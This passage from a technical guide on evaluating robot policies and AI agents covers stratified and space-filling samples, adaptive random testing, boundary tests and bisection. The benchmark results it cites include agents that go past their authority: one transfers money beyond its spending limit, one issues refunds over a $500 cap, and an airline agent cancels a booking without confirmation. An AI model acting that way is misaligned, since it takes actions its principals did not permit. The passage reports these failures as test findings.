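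Frankl and colleagues show how finding such failures can mislead a developer. In one of their examples, a program fails in 1.5% of uses. One large failure region accounts for 1% of uses and five small ones for 0.1% each, and each region is inside its own stratum. The developer has six tests and wants to reduce the failure rate to 1% or less by fixing whatever failures they reveal. With one test in each stratum, the developer has a 50% chance of hitting each small region and a 1% chance of hitting the large one. These tests reveal at least one failure 97% of the time, compared with 9% for six tests drawn from the operational distribution.

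However, the developer meets the target only 4.1% of the time with stratified tests and 5.8% with operational tests. Meeting it requires fixing either the large region or all five small ones, and six operational tests could find the large region, compared with one stratified test. The calculation assumes that each fix removes exactly one failure region and breaks nothing else. Retraining a policy doesn't guarantee this, because it can change behaviour on inputs that used to work.

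Rare failures are still worth testing for if they do enough harm. Chen and colleagues cite a 1993 result by Tsoukalas, Duran and Ntafos that, if no test fails, the best allocation makes n_i proportional to the stratum's share multiplied by the cost of a failure there. Suppose out-of-date data can make the refund agent pay a customer twice, and this costs 20 times as much as an ordinary failure. The stratum with out-of-date data would then get about 50 of the 300 runs instead of 3.

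### Locating failures when results vary

These theorems all concern the chance of seeing at least one failure, which is a weak goal for most learned policies. A policy that fails 14% of the time has a 95% chance of failing at least once in 20 random runs, so stratifying can hardly improve on that. The tester usually needs to know where the failures are, which the theorems do not cover.

In the example with ten equal strata, two runs in each are too few to locate the problem. A single failure in the fourth stratum could come from a 50% failure rate there or from a 5% rate everywhere. With ten runs per stratum, a stratum that fails half the time would show about five failures. If every stratum failed 5% of the time, the chance of seeing five or more failures in at least one of them would be below 1 in 1,000. A hundred random runs would also put about ten in each stratum, so a tester who recorded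 each run's stratum would learn almost as much. Choosing the number of runs per stratum in advance matters much more when some strata are rare.

Like the model of Frankl and colleagues, the theorems assume that each input always passes or always fails. The detection formulas still hold for a policy whose results vary on the same input, as long as θ_i is the average failure probability in the stratum and every run uses a fresh input. But dividing the strata further helps less, because even a stratum with a single input can give mixed results. If an agent task fails 30% of the time, a single run misses the problem 70% of the time.

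Repeating an input is therefore no longer pointless, but it gives less information about the stratum's average than a new input does. On most of Li and colleagues' tasks, Claude Opus 5 passed either every run or none, so a second run of the same task would usually give the same result as the first. Repeats are worthwhile when the tester wants to know whether results on a particular task vary between runs, or when writing a new task takes much more work than running an old one.

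## Space-filling samples for continuous factors

Many factors vary continuously, such as the position of a nut on a table, the brightness of a room or the price of an order. To stratify such a factor, the tester must divide its range into levels, and a small failure region can lie within one level and go untested. A space-filling sample instead spreads the test points over the whole range of every factor to leave few large gaps.

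Random draws leave many gaps when runs are few. If a tester divides the input space into 50 equal cells and draws 50 random points, each cell has a 0.98^50, or 36%, chance of staying empty, so about 18 cells will get no points. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) warns that a small random sample can also, by chance, take too many points from areas where a policy does well or badly.

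### Largest gap and discrepancy

Both common measures of evenness assume that each of the d factors runs from 0 to 1. The largest gap, h, is the distance from the emptiest place in the input space to its nearest test point:

h = max over x of (distance from x to the nearest test point)

Any failure region that contains a ball of radius greater than h must contain a test point. A small h therefore helps find failures, although a policy that sometimes succeeds in the region may still pass the test there.

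Discrepancy measures how unevenly points are spread over a space. The usual version, star discrepancy (D*), is the largest difference, over all boxes with one corner at the origin, between the share of points inside the box and the share of the space the box fills. If a box fills 20% of the space and holds 14 of 50 points (28%), the difference for that box is 8 percentage points. When the points are used to estimate the average of a function f, the error is at most V(f) · D*, where V(f) measures how much f varies over the space (Kucherenko, Albrecht and Saltelli, 2015, *Exploring multi-dimensional spaces*).

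### Grids and Latin hypercubes

To build a grid, the tester picks m evenly spaced values for each of the d factors and runs every combination, which takes m^d runs. If each value is the midpoint of one of m equal intervals, the largest gap is √d / (2m). The weakness of a grid is that it repeats the same few values of each factor. A 7 × 7 grid of positions and brightness levels takes 49 runs but tries only seven brightness levels, so if only brightness matters, the tester runs each useful test seven times.

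McKay, Beckman and Conover published a remedy in 1979, the Latin hypercube. For n runs, the tester divides every factor's range into n equal intervals and uses each interval exactly once. You can draw one by hand for five runs of a robot task with two factors, the object's position (0 to 50 cm) and the brightness of the room (0 to 1,000 lux):

1. Cut both ranges into five equal intervals and number them 1 to 5.
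2. List the position intervals in order: 1, 2, 3, 4, 5.
3. Shuffle the brightness intervals, for example into 3, 5, 1, 4, 2.
4. Pair the two lists and mark the resulting cells.
5. Pick a random point inside each marked cell.

| | 0–10 cm | 10–20 cm | 20–30 cm | 30–40 cm | 40–50 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800–1,000 lux | | × | | | |
| 600–800 lux | | | | × | |
| 400–600 lux | × | | | | |
| 200–400 lux | | | | | × |
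| 0–200 lux | | | × | | |

Every row and column has one mark. A third factor, such as camera height, needs another shuffled list but no more runs.

With 50 runs, a Latin hypercube always puts a point in any band that covers at least 4% of a single factor's range, because such a band contains at least one whole interval. Fifty random draws would miss a 4% band 13% of the time.

A Latin hypercube does not give the same guarantee for combinations of factors. If the shuffle happened to give 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, all the points would lie near a diagonal, and the robot would never face a distant object in a dark room. Lin and Tang (2022), in *Latin Hypercubes and Space-filling Designs*, show a random Latin hypercube with nearly this fault. One way to fix it is to build the hypercube from an orthogonal array, a table of levels in which all combinations of a few factors appear equally often. In their example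 with nine runs and four factors, dividing the ranges of any two factors into thirds gives nine combinations, each containing exactly one point.

The same limitation affects estimates of the average. Lin and Tang give a 1987 result by Stein for large n:

Var(Latin hypercube) ≈ (1/n) · [Var(f) − Σ Var(f_j)]

Here f_j, the main effect of factor j, is the difference between the average result at each value of that factor and the overall average. A Latin hypercube removes the variance due to main effects but not that due to interactions between factors. Suppose a policy fails whenever the room is in the darker half of its range and the object is in the farther half. Main effects then account for two thirds of the variance, and the design removes that part. If the policy instead fails when exactly one of these conditions holds, both main effects are zero and the design does not reduce the variance.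 *The generalization of Latin hypercube sampling* (2015) contrasts this with stratified sampling, where the reduction depends only on how much the strata's averages differ.

### Sobol sequences

A Sobol sequence fills the space by repeated halving. For a single factor, the method writes 1, 2, 3 and 4 in binary as 1, 10, 11 and 100, then places the digits in reverse order after the binary point. This gives 0.1, 0.01, 0.11 and 0.001, or 1/2, 1/4, 3/4 and 1/8. Each new batch of points falls midway between the old ones. For further factors, the method recombines the binary digits according to a fixed table, chosen to keep the points balanced across several factors at once.

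With a good table, each successive block of 2^d points puts exactly one point in each of the 2^d cells formed by splitting each factor's range in half. For five factors, 32 runs would cover all 32 combinations of low and high halves, while a Latin hypercube of 32 runs might miss some.

Scrambling randomizes the sequence while preserving its balance. Owen's method randomly either swaps the two halves of a factor's range or leaves them in place, then does the same with the two quarters within each half, and so on. Each point is then equally likely to land anywhere, so the sample average is unbiased. Scrambling again gives a new sample of the same quality.

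The exact balance holds for blocks whose size is a power of two. Ankile and colleagues generate their points in such blocks but test policies on 50 at a time, so their samples are only approximately balanced. If 64 runs are feasible, 64 is a better choice than 50.

Sobol samples are also easy to extend, because the next points in the sequence fill gaps left by the earlier ones. A Latin hypercube needs the number of runs fixed in advance, because going from five intervals per factor to six means moving the old points. This difference matters on a real robot, where a session may end early or leave time for more runs.

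### Maximin and farthest-point selection

Other designs are based on distance. A maximin design makes the smallest distance between any two points as large as possible, while a minimax design makes the largest distance from any location in the space to its nearest design point as small as possible. Maximin designs tend to put points near the edges of the space, and several points may have nearly the same value of one factor. Lin and Tang describe a compromise, which is to search only among Latin hypercubes for one with well-separated points.

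Finding the best design is a hard optimisation problem, but farthest-point selection finds a good one with little computation. It starts with any point and repeatedly adds the point farthest from its nearest chosen point. The largest gap it leaves is at most twice the largest gap in the best design with the same number of points.

To prove this, suppose the largest gap after n points is h. The n points and the place farthest from them are all at least h apart, which makes n + 1 places. In any other design with n points, two of these places must have the same nearest design point. That point can't be closer than h/2 to both, so the other design's largest gap is at least h/2.

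Farthest-point selection is suited to finding failures, and it can fill gaps around existing runs. However, the success rate on the points it selects is a poor estimate of the average success rate, because it may test the edges of the input space far more often than they occur in use.

### How fast the error falls

With n random points, the typical error of an estimated average is σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of f. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many runs, regardless of the number of factors, d. For a low-discrepancy sample such as a Sobol sequence, the error bound is proportional to (ln n)^d / n. For large n this approaches 1/n, so doubling the runs nearly halves the bound.

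The bound is useless for small samples with many factors. For five factors and 50 points, (ln 50)^5 / 50 is about 18, although no success rate can be wrong by more than 1. The expression only begins to fall once n exceeds e^d, which is 148 for five factors. Sobol samples often do much better than this bound, as Kucherenko and colleagues found on test functions with known averages. They fitted the error to n^(−α), where a larger α means that the error falls faster:

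| Test function | Random | Latin hypercube | Sobol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 360 factors, a few dominant | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.94 |
| 100 equally important factors, weak interactions | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| 10 equally important factors, strong interactions | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.64 |

On functions with equally important factors and weak interactions, the Latin hypercube could beat the Sobol sequence when there were few points.

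Unlike these functions, a learned policy may give different results for the same input, and no placement of the points removes that variation. For the nut-fitting policy, even a sample that perfectly matched the shares of hard and easy states would reduce the standard error by only about a quarter compared with random draws.

### Many factors, few runs

Splitting each of five factors into thirds gives 3^5 = 243 cells. Fifty points leave at least 193 of them empty under any design. Fifty random points would occupy about 45 cells on average, so the best possible design reaches only about five more. If a policy fails in just one cell, and nothing suggests which, 50 runs have at most a 21% chance of entering it. Lin and Tang call good coverage of a whole high-dimensional space with few points "a very ambitious, if not hopeless, undertaking".

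Space-filling samples still help when only a few factors matter. Suppose only brightness and position, out of five factors, affect a policy. If each is divided into thirds, the 50 points average more than five in each of the nine combinations. A Sobol sample stays well spread when only some of its factors are considered. A grid with two values for each of the five factors takes 32 runs but tries only four combinations of brightness and position, eight times each. Stratifying on two factors requires choosing them first, but with a space-filling sample the tester doesn't need to know beforehand which factors matter.

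Kucherenko and colleagues describe this with the effective dimension, the number of factors needed to explain 99% of the variance of f. They argue that in most mathematical models a few factors matter a lot and many hardly at all. Whether this holds for a given policy has to be tested. Their definition also has a version that counts how many factors interact at once. A low value of this version helps too, because the sample then only needs to be even over small groups of factors. The order of the factors can also matter, so a tester who suspects that certain factors are important should assign them to the first coordinates of the Sobol sequence.

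### Adaptive random testing

Software testers developed their own version of farthest-point selection. Adaptive random testing, introduced in 2001, rests on the observation that inputs which make a program fail often lie next to each other. If a test passes, its neighbours will probably pass too, so the next test should be far away. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing*, describe the original procedure:

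1. Run one random input.
2. Draw a fixed number of random candidates, say ten.
3. For each candidate, find the distance to the nearest input already run.
4. Run the candidate for which this distance is largest.
5. Repeat from step 2 until a test fails or the budget runs out.

The main criticism of adaptive random testing is the time it spends computing distances. Arcuri and Briand (2011), in *Adaptive random testing*, tried the method on 3,727 programs with planted faults, using nearly ten trillion test cases. On a small program that classifies triangles, plain random testing found failures in a few milliseconds, while the adaptive method took prohibitively long. They also objected that earlier studies had relied on simulations or on programs with unrealistically high failure rates. For a small, fixed number of tests, where computing distances takes little time, the adaptive method was only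 slightly more likely than random testing to find a failure.

Bertrand Meyer, whose group works on automated software testing, rejected the evidence in his reply, *Testing insights* (2011). He wrote that planted faults are a poor guide to the mistakes programmers really make, and that his group's research used only real faults. This is a fair worry about how often each method finds a failure, but the distance calculations still take just as much computation. Huang and colleagues reviewed 140 papers and found that the adaptive method usually needs fewer tests to find a failure but may still take more time overall.

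The objection about computing time mostly doesn't apply to learned policies. With ten candidates per step, choosing 50 tests requires 12,250 distance calculations, which take a computer a fraction of a second, while a single robot run can take most of a minute. By contrast, a million tests of a fast program would require about five trillion calculations. Even for learned policies, the small gain in Arcuri and Briand's fixed-size tests is a reason to expect only modest improvement. The simulations in Huang and colleagues' survey also mostly used four factors or fewer, where spreading points out is easiest.

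### Testing real robots on shared Sobol states

Ankile and colleagues used Sobol samples to compare policies on three real-robot tasks: inserting a marker into a holder, threading a nut onto a peg and seating a cable in two clips. After each round of training, they tested all of that round's policies on the same 50 scrambled-Sobol starting states, none of which they had used to collect training data. For each state, an operator placed the objects according to a diagram and ran every policy from that placement. The policies had anonymous labels, reshuffled for each state, and the team matched labels to policies only after the session.

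Testing every policy from the same starting states ensures that none gets an easier set. It also allows a paired test, which uses only the states where one policy succeeded and the other failed. Hiding the policy labels keeps the operator from favouring a policy when placing objects or judging results. Alternating between policies, instead of testing each in a separate session, spreads changes in lighting or motor temperature across all of them.

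The team kept tests separate from training for several reasons. During training, operators stepped in before mistakes became irreversible. Some of those runs would have succeeded without help, so counting interventions as failures would overstate the failure rate. The training states also leaned towards hard cases, because the team deliberately returned to states where the policy had failed. For the marker and nut tasks, the team drew a new block of test states each round to avoid gradually tuning the policies to one set. As a result, success rates from different rounds are not directly comparable. On the cable task, they instead tested 15 policies from all rounds on one block, for a total of 750 runs.

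Fifty shared states are still too few to measure small differences reliably. In the final round of the nut task, one policy succeeded from 31 of the 50 states and the other from 36 of the same 50. The 95% interval for the difference ran from 8 percentage points in favour of the first policy to 26 in favour of the second.

To justify running all policies in one session, Ankile and colleagues cite a case from *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* by Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024). A policy for folding shirts had succeeded in 13 of 20 runs from four starting states. After the lab was reorganised, it failed in all 8 runs from the same four states, including 4 runs from two states where it had never failed before. Because the starting states were the same, Kress-Gazit and colleagues could suspect a change in the surroundings rather than harder tests. A space-filling sample of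 positions would not have accounted for this change, since they had not varied whatever changed in the lab.

Ankile and colleagues also found that Sobol samples improve training. In simulation, policies trained on demonstrations from Sobol starting states succeeded 79.0% of the time on one task, compared with 70.8% for uniformly random starting states. On a version with wider ranges, the rates were 52.6% and 49.0%. These gains show that better-spread demonstrations can produce a better policy. The claim that Sobol test states measure a policy more accurately rests on the theory of low-discrepancy samples, not on these results.

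### Practical choices

**Scaling.** Distance-based methods need a common scale because 10 cm and 10° are not comparable. Testers usually map each factor's range to the interval from 0 to 1. Ankile and colleagues also weighted some factors less when choosing training states, and in the nut task they counted the peg's position 0.3 times as much as the nut's. Latin hypercubes and Sobol sequences don't need weights, but a tester who wants the average over actual use should stretch each factor to match its distribution in use. For order value, a coordinate of 0.5 then corresponds to the median instead of the middle of the price range. If factors are correlated in use, the tester has to use their joint distribution.

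When a factor is an angle, the distance between values a and b should be the smaller of |a − b| and 360° − |a − b|. Directions of 359° and 1° are only 2° apart, but farthest-point selection using |a − b| alone treats them as opposite extremes and wastes runs on both.

Some sampled points are physically impossible, such as those that put a nut and a peg in the same place. The simplest solution is to generate more points than necessary and discard the invalid ones, as Ankile and colleagues do in their wider simulated task. Discarding points disturbs the exact balance of a Sobol block and leaves some intervals of a Latin hypercube empty, so the tester should check the spread of the remaining points. Moving each invalid point to the nearest valid position instead would crowd the tests along the edge of the invalid region.

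**Categorical factors.** Tool behaviours have no natural distance between them. A time-out, for example, isn't halfway between normal service and out-of-date data. For the refund agent, a tester could treat order value and days since purchase as continuous factors and run a separate block of 16 Sobol points for each of the three tool behaviours, 48 runs in all. With many categories this takes too many runs, so the tester can instead add a Sobol coordinate for the category and divide its range into equal parts, one per level. The cable task similarly uses a coordinate for each clip's angle, which has only three possible values. Customer messages are even harder to handle because it is difficult to define a useful distance between texts.

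**Error estimates.** The points in a Sobol block are not independent, so the usual formula for the standard error doesn't strictly apply. It is better to run several independently scrambled blocks and measure how much their averages differ. Ankile and colleagues tested one nut policy on three separate blocks of 50 states, and it succeeded from 29, 23 and 25 of them. The average is 51%, and the spread between blocks gives a standard error of about 3.5 points. This estimate is rough because there are only three blocks, and it includes any drift in the lab between sessions. For a fixed number of trials, using more blocks makes the error estimate more reliable, but each block is smaller and covers the space less evenly.

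## Boundary tests: where success turns into failure

Space-filling samples spread runs evenly, so many land well inside regions where the policy nearly always works or nearly always fails. Boundary tests concentrate the runs at the edges of those regions. An ordinary program's specification usually defines where its edges are, but testers often have to find a learned policy's edges themselves.

### Boundary-value analysis and domain testing

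Boundary-value analysis tests a program at the edges of its equivalence classes. SWEN90006's *Boundary-Value Analysis*, a set of university course notes, explains that programmers often make mistakes there because `if` statements and loops set the boundaries between classes. In an ordinary program, the 30-day refund limit would be a single comparison, `days <= 30`. If a programmer types `<` instead of `<=`, the program is wrong only on day 30. If test requests are spread evenly over 60 days, a random one has a 1 in 60 chance of exposing the mistake.

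ASTQB's *Chapter 4*, a study text for software testers, describes two versions of the method. Two-value analysis tests a boundary value and its nearest neighbour in the next class, here days 30 and 31. Three-value analysis tests the boundary value and both neighbours, here days 29, 30 and 31. Testing day 29 would catch a programmer's mistake of writing `days == 30`, which gives the right answer on days 30 and 31 but refuses everyone earlier. ISTQB's *Boundary Value Analysis white paper* (2025) points out that the method needs values with an order, and that everything between two values in a class must also belong to that class.

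When a program has n numeric inputs, testers usually vary one at a time. They run each input at its minimum, just above the minimum, just below the maximum and at the maximum, while keeping the others at typical values. One more run with every input at a typical value brings the total to 4n + 1 tests. Adding a value just outside each end of every input's range, which the program should reject, raises the total to 6n + 1. Three inputs need 13 or 19 tests, and ten need 41 or 61. *DSpec2Test* (2026), a tool that generates tests from formal specifications, also sets one variable at a time to a boundary value.

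These tests can miss mistakes in a boundary that depends on two inputs together. Lee White and Edward Cohen addressed this in 1980 with domain testing. Suppose a shop refunds an order without review if price plus shipping is at most $200. On a graph of price against shipping, the boundary is a sloping line. The tester picks two points on the line and one just outside it, between them:

| Price | Shipping | Required result | Mistake it exposes |
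|---|---|---|---|
| $190 | $10 | refund | program counts shipping twice |
| $150 | $50 | refund | program counts shipping twice |
| $170 | $30.01 | review | program ignores shipping |

For a program with n inputs, White and Cohen test n points on the boundary and one just off it. If the required and programmed boundaries are both straight and the program behaves differently on each side, these tests detect any shift in the boundary larger than the small distance to the point off it.

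### Specified and behavioural boundaries

A learned policy has no line of code that marks where its behaviour changes. The shop's rule creates a specified boundary between days 30 and 31, where the required answer changes. A behavioural boundary, where the policy's success changes, may lie elsewhere.

A refund agent might treat a 30-day refund limit as one calendar month. For an order placed on 15 April, the last date it allows a refund is 15 May, which is day 30, so tests on days 29, 30 and 31 all pass. For an order placed on 15 January, it wrongly accepts a request on 15 February, which is day 31. For an order placed on 15 February, outside a leap year, it wrongly refuses requests on days 29 and 30. The tester needs to repeat the three tests with orders from different months.

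Language models can also make more mistakes near a specified boundary because close quantities are harder to compare. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues, 2026) tested small models on questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. Accuracy dropped sharply as the two quantities approached equality. In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026), a Llama model compared numbers correctly 75.2% of the time when one was 5% larger than the other and 89.2% when it was three times as large. A Mistral model's accuracy did not depend as clearly on the ratio. These results suggest testing near the boundary, but they don't give error rates for current agents, which can calculate with tools.

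Testing at a specified boundary shows whether the policy applies the rule, provided the tester checks both sides. If refunds are allowed for 30 days, an agent that refuses every refund still passes a test on day 31. In *AdaT²*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) generated tests for four customer-service agents from conditions the agents had stated in earlier conversations. The test sets covered 71 to 147 distinct boundaries per agent, but they tested both sides of only 7% to 21% of them. Coverage scores can hide this gap. For example, *AgentAssay* (2026) counts a tool parameter's boundary as tested once any run has used a value at or near the parameter's minimum or maximum.

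A test at a behavioural boundary shows how far good performance extends and how close normal use is to failure. The boundary may occur where the task's requirements don't change. For example, the nut-fitting robot has the same job at every angle of the nut, but its success rate varies greatly with the starting state.

The boundary can also be a wide band of falling success probability. In Zeng, Huang and He's *LOCA-bench* (2026), agents did the same kinds of office tasks with increasing amounts of information to read. Claude-4.5-Opus, which has a context window of 200,000 tokens, succeeded as follows, with 75 runs at each length:

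| Information to read (tokens) | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 8,000 | 96.0% |
| 32,000 | 84.0% |
| 64,000 | 65.3% |
| 96,000 | 45.3% |
| 128,000 | 34.0% |
| 256,000 | 14.7% |

The agent's tool calls and reasoning also take up space in the window, so these figures understate how full it was. Even so, a tester who tried only lengths just above and below 200,000 tokens would have missed most of the decline.

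### Bisection

If a policy succeeds at one value of a factor and fails at another, there is a boundary between the two values. Bisection narrows down its location by running the policy at the midpoint, keeping the half with a success at one end and a failure at the other, and repeating.

Suppose a robot succeeds at 1,000 lux and fails in darkness, and that its true edge, unknown to the tester, is at 300 lux:

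| Step | Light tested (lux) | Result | The edge is between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | success | 0 and 500 |
| 2 | 250 | failure | 250 and 500 |
| 3 | 375 | success | 250 and 375 |
| 4 | 312.5 | success | 250 and 312.5 |
| 5 | 281.3 | failure | 281.3 and 312.5 |
| 6 | 296.9 | failure | 296.9 and 312.5 |
| 7 | 304.7 | success | 296.9 and 304.7 |
| 8 | 300.8 | success | 296.9 and 300.8 |

Each step halves the interval, so eight steps reduce it to 1/256 of the range, or 3.9 lux. An evenly spaced grid would need 255 runs between the two ends for the same precision.

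This assumes that repeated runs at the same brightness always give the same result. If success is random near the edge, one unlucky run can make the tester discard the half that contains it, and later steps can't recover from this. The tester can instead define the edge as the point where the success probability is 50%, run each step several times and follow the majority. For a 95% chance that all eight decisions are right, it is enough to limit the error probability of each to 0.05/8, or 0.625%. The binomial distribution then gives the number of runs:

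| Success probability at the tested point | Runs needed for that step |
|---|---|
| 90% or 10% | 7 |
| 80% or 20% | 15 |
| 70% or 30% | 37 |
| 60% or 40% | 153 |

The number of runs needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the distance between the success probability and 50%. If the robot's success probability follows a smooth S-shaped (logistic) curve from 10% at 250 lux to 90% at 350 lux, the first three steps need at most seven runs each. The fourth step, where the probability is 63%, needs more than 80, and the eighth, at 50.9%, needs about 21,000.

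That precision is unnecessary because the robot performs almost equally well at 297 and 301 lux. The tester should stop when the interval is about as narrow as the band, then fit a curve to runs at several brightness levels. The useful result is the band, here 250 to 350 lux. The 90% end of the band matters more than the midpoint for setting a safe operating limit.

### Searching for edges in several dimensions

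Bisection needs a known success, a known failure and a line between them. Feldt and Dobslaw (2019), in *Towards Automated Boundary Value Testing with Program Derivatives and Search*, proposed a way to look for boundaries without knowing where they might be. They adapted the derivative from calculus: a small change in the input that causes a large change in the output suggests a boundary. *Automated Black-Box Boundary Value Detection* (2022) gives the formula for a program P and inputs a and b:

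PDQ(a, b) = d_o(P(a), P(b)) / d_i(a, b)

Here d_o is the distance between the outputs and d_i the distance between the inputs. In a working refund program, days 12 and 13 give the same output, so their quotient is zero, while days 30 and 31 give different outputs, so their quotient is positive. A search program tries many pairs and keeps those with high quotients. *Boundary Value Exploration for Software Analysis* (2020) uses this approach, which it calls boundary value exploration, to propose candidate boundaries. These can reveal that the program's actual boundaries differ from the intended ones.

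Such a search can find false boundaries when results are random. If a policy succeeds half the time throughout a region, half of all pairs there will consist of one success and one failure, and the quotient for these pairs rises as the two inputs get closer. The tester should therefore compare each input's success rate over repeated runs.

*Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing* (Riccio and Tonella, 2020) applied a related idea to neural networks. Its tool, DeepJanus, searches for pairs of similar inputs that produce different behaviour, such as two nearly identical roads where a simulated car stays in its lane on one and leaves it on the other. It favours pairs that are far apart, so that together they trace the frontier between the behaviours. DeepJanus characterised this frontier better than an earlier tool, DLFuzz. A 2021 successor, DeepHyperion,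 instead fills a map of readable features, such as how sharply a road bends, with inputs that cause or nearly cause failures. SETBVE (2026) similarly searches for varied inputs at the boundaries of ordinary programs.

Level-set estimation searches for the line or surface where the success probability crosses a chosen limit, say 80%. The tester fits a surrogate model, a fast statistical model that predicts the policy's success on untried inputs. Gaussian processes are a common choice because they also give an uncertainty range for each prediction. An algorithm that Gotovos, Casati and colleagues published in 2013 classifies an input as good if its whole range lies above the limit and bad if its whole range lies below. It next tests the undecided input whose range extends furthest on both sides of the limit.

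Unlike bisection, this method uses every run to improve predictions at nearby inputs, and it can handle random results and several factors at once. But it usually assumes that success changes smoothly. If performance drops suddenly at an exact limit, the fitted model will show a gradual decline, and direct tests on both sides of the limit are better.

### Testing agents at exact limits

Many of an agent's limits are numbers that the tester can set or reach exactly. With invented limits, the tests could look like this:

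| Limit | Values to test |
|---|---|
| Refunds within 30 days | days 29, 30 and 31 |
| Spending authority of $500 | $499.99, $500.00 and $500.01, then two linked payments of $300 |
| Step budget of 20 tool calls | tasks that need at least 19, 20 and 21 calls |
| Tool output cut at 6,000 characters | 5,999, 6,000 and 6,001 characters, with the needed fact at the end |
| Context window of 200,000 tokens | 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% full, then just over |

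Context length needs wider spacing because success may fall long before the limit.

A test of a limit has to reach that limit. *Bounded Loops* (2026) describes tests in which a worker needed 0.4 seconds per attempt and the time limit was 60 seconds. These tests would have passed whether or not the system enforced the limit. When the developers removed the enforcement and ran a test that did reach the limit, the run took 60.1 seconds against a declared limit of 2 seconds.

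**Spending authority.** In *Agent Money Benchmark*, Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026) gave 12 models 27 tasks each that involved buying data within a budget. The agents succeeded in 304 of 324 runs (93.8%). The benchmark's developer, BlockRun, also operates the gateway the models ran through. GPT-6 Astra made no payment or budget errors in the benchmark's 80 payment tasks. By the rule for clean runs, its error rate on tasks of this kind could still be as high as about 3.7%.

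In *Bank-World* (2026), a Gemini model transferred $51,800 when it had authority for only $43,650. GPT's Sol model sometimes paid $20.47 less than the approved amount, which also failed because the task required an exact match. In *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), a customer asked support staff with a $500 refund limit for $1,200. With no limit built into the refund tool, one setup issued a refund in 54 of 60 runs. Such a large request tests whether the agent respects the limit at all, but not how it handles a request just over the limit, such as $500.01.

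A limit can also apply to a total. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) describes an agent that correctly checks an insurance total against a $250,000 limit, after which a later step adds a $75,000 claim that pushes the total over the limit. Each step would pass if tested alone.

**Time limits.** In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked agents to work for a stated time, from about a minute to 60 hours. GPT-6 Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 39% and Fable 5.1 in 4%. Fable ran over on 79% of the shortest requests and stopped early on 89% of the longest, so a test at a single duration would have been misleading. Because these requests were to fill a period, deadlines need a separate test in which finishing early is fine.

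Success also depends on how the limit is presented to the agent. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026), negotiating agents nearly always closed a deal when the limit was a number of turns. When the limit was in clock time, they often did better if each turn showed the time remaining.

**Step and token budgets.** *ToolBottleneckBench* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) lengthened a chain of records that agents had to follow. Across 20 combinations of model and settings, success was 91.2% when the task needed 2 tool calls, 87.5% at 6, 85.0% at 14 and 0% at 30. At 30 calls, 69 of the 80 runs exceeded the budget of 128,000 tokens per run, so the drop to 0% is weak evidence about whether the models could have followed the chain with more tokens. To find where success drops, a tester could try 22 calls next, then 18 or 26 depending on the result.

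A boundary test can also vary the budget instead of the task. In *Schema-Agnostic Graph Reasoning Agent for Hybrid Knowledge Graphs* (2026), the agent ran out of tool calls on 118 of 258 questions with a limit of 10, and on 11 with a limit of 30. Accuracy rose sharply up to 30 calls and then levelled off, so the failures that remain beyond that point have other causes.

*Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan, 2026) studied an agent that diagnoses computer faults. The surrounding software cut long tool results at a fixed number of characters, which damaged 3,827 of 11,189 results. A list near the start of these results reached the model 99.3% of the time, while a later list reached it only 4.7% of the time.

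The loss didn't always cause a wrong answer. In a controlled test, the agent found the fault in 15 of 15 runs with the cut and 14 of 15 without it, but the cut raised the median number of tool calls from 53 to 68. On a larger trace where the agent had no other way to identify the cause, it succeeded in none of 5 runs with the cut and 3 of 6 without it. A boundary test should therefore put the only copy of a needed fact beyond the cut and record the number of tool calls as well as success.

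Ordinary tests may rarely reach this limit. *TurnCost* (2026) found that only 0.9% of 56,164 tool results from coding agents were cut off. Agents narrowed their query 76.9% of the time when the software's message suggested how to recover, compared with 44.0% when it only marked the cut, so the message's wording is another factor to vary.

Some specified boundaries are yes-or-no conditions with no numeric scale, such as whether a customer has confirmed a cancellation. *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested such conditions by changing one customer action at a chosen point in a conversation. An automatic check flagged 81 runs as real faults, and the team confirmed 43 by hand. In one, an airline agent cancelled an $8,872 booking without asking for confirmation, before the customer could withdraw the request.

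The later method by Lin, Yu and colleagues detected all eight faults they planted in an airline agent's policy, but only four of the eight they planted in a retail agent's. If a language model writes the tests, the tester should specify the boundary values. In *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (2026), unit tests written by language models covered only 24% of the required negative values and 39% of the empty ones.

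### Failure islands and joint boundaries

Boundary tests can miss a failure island, a small failure region surrounded by successes. Boundary-value analysis assumes that everything between two members of a class belongs to that class, but a policy can fail between two inputs on which it succeeds. If a robot succeeds at both 200 and 800 lux, bisection won't search between them, even if glare makes the robot fail around 500. A refund agent could pass on days 29, 30 and 31 but mishandle every order placed on 29 February. Space-filling samples are better for finding islands, and bisection can then measure their size.

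A policy may also fail well away from the boundary. In *Empirical Characterization of Temporal Constraint Processing in LLMs* (2025), eight small models judged whether a deadline had passed. Each scored either above 95% or below 50%. If one of the weaker models failed at a deadline, that would not show that the deadline caused the difficulty, so a boundary test also needs cases far from the deadline for comparison.

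Boundaries often depend on several factors. Xu and colleagues increased the number of tools shown to an agent from 8 to 128. For six combinations of model and settings, this lowered success by 43.7 percentage points when replies were capped at 1,024 tokens, but by only 2.7 points when the cap was 16,384. The largest workable tool menu therefore depends on the cap. *AgentLongBench* (2026) found that agents did worse when the answer lay in dense tool logs, even at the same total context length.

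One bisection finds one point on such a boundary, with the other factors fixed. To trace the boundary over two factors, the tester can repeat the search at several values of the second factor. Five searches of eight steps each take 40 runs if repeating a test always gives the same result. With four other factors at five values each, covering every combination takes 625 searches, or 5,000 runs, before any repeats.

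## Covering arrays: testing every combination of a few factors

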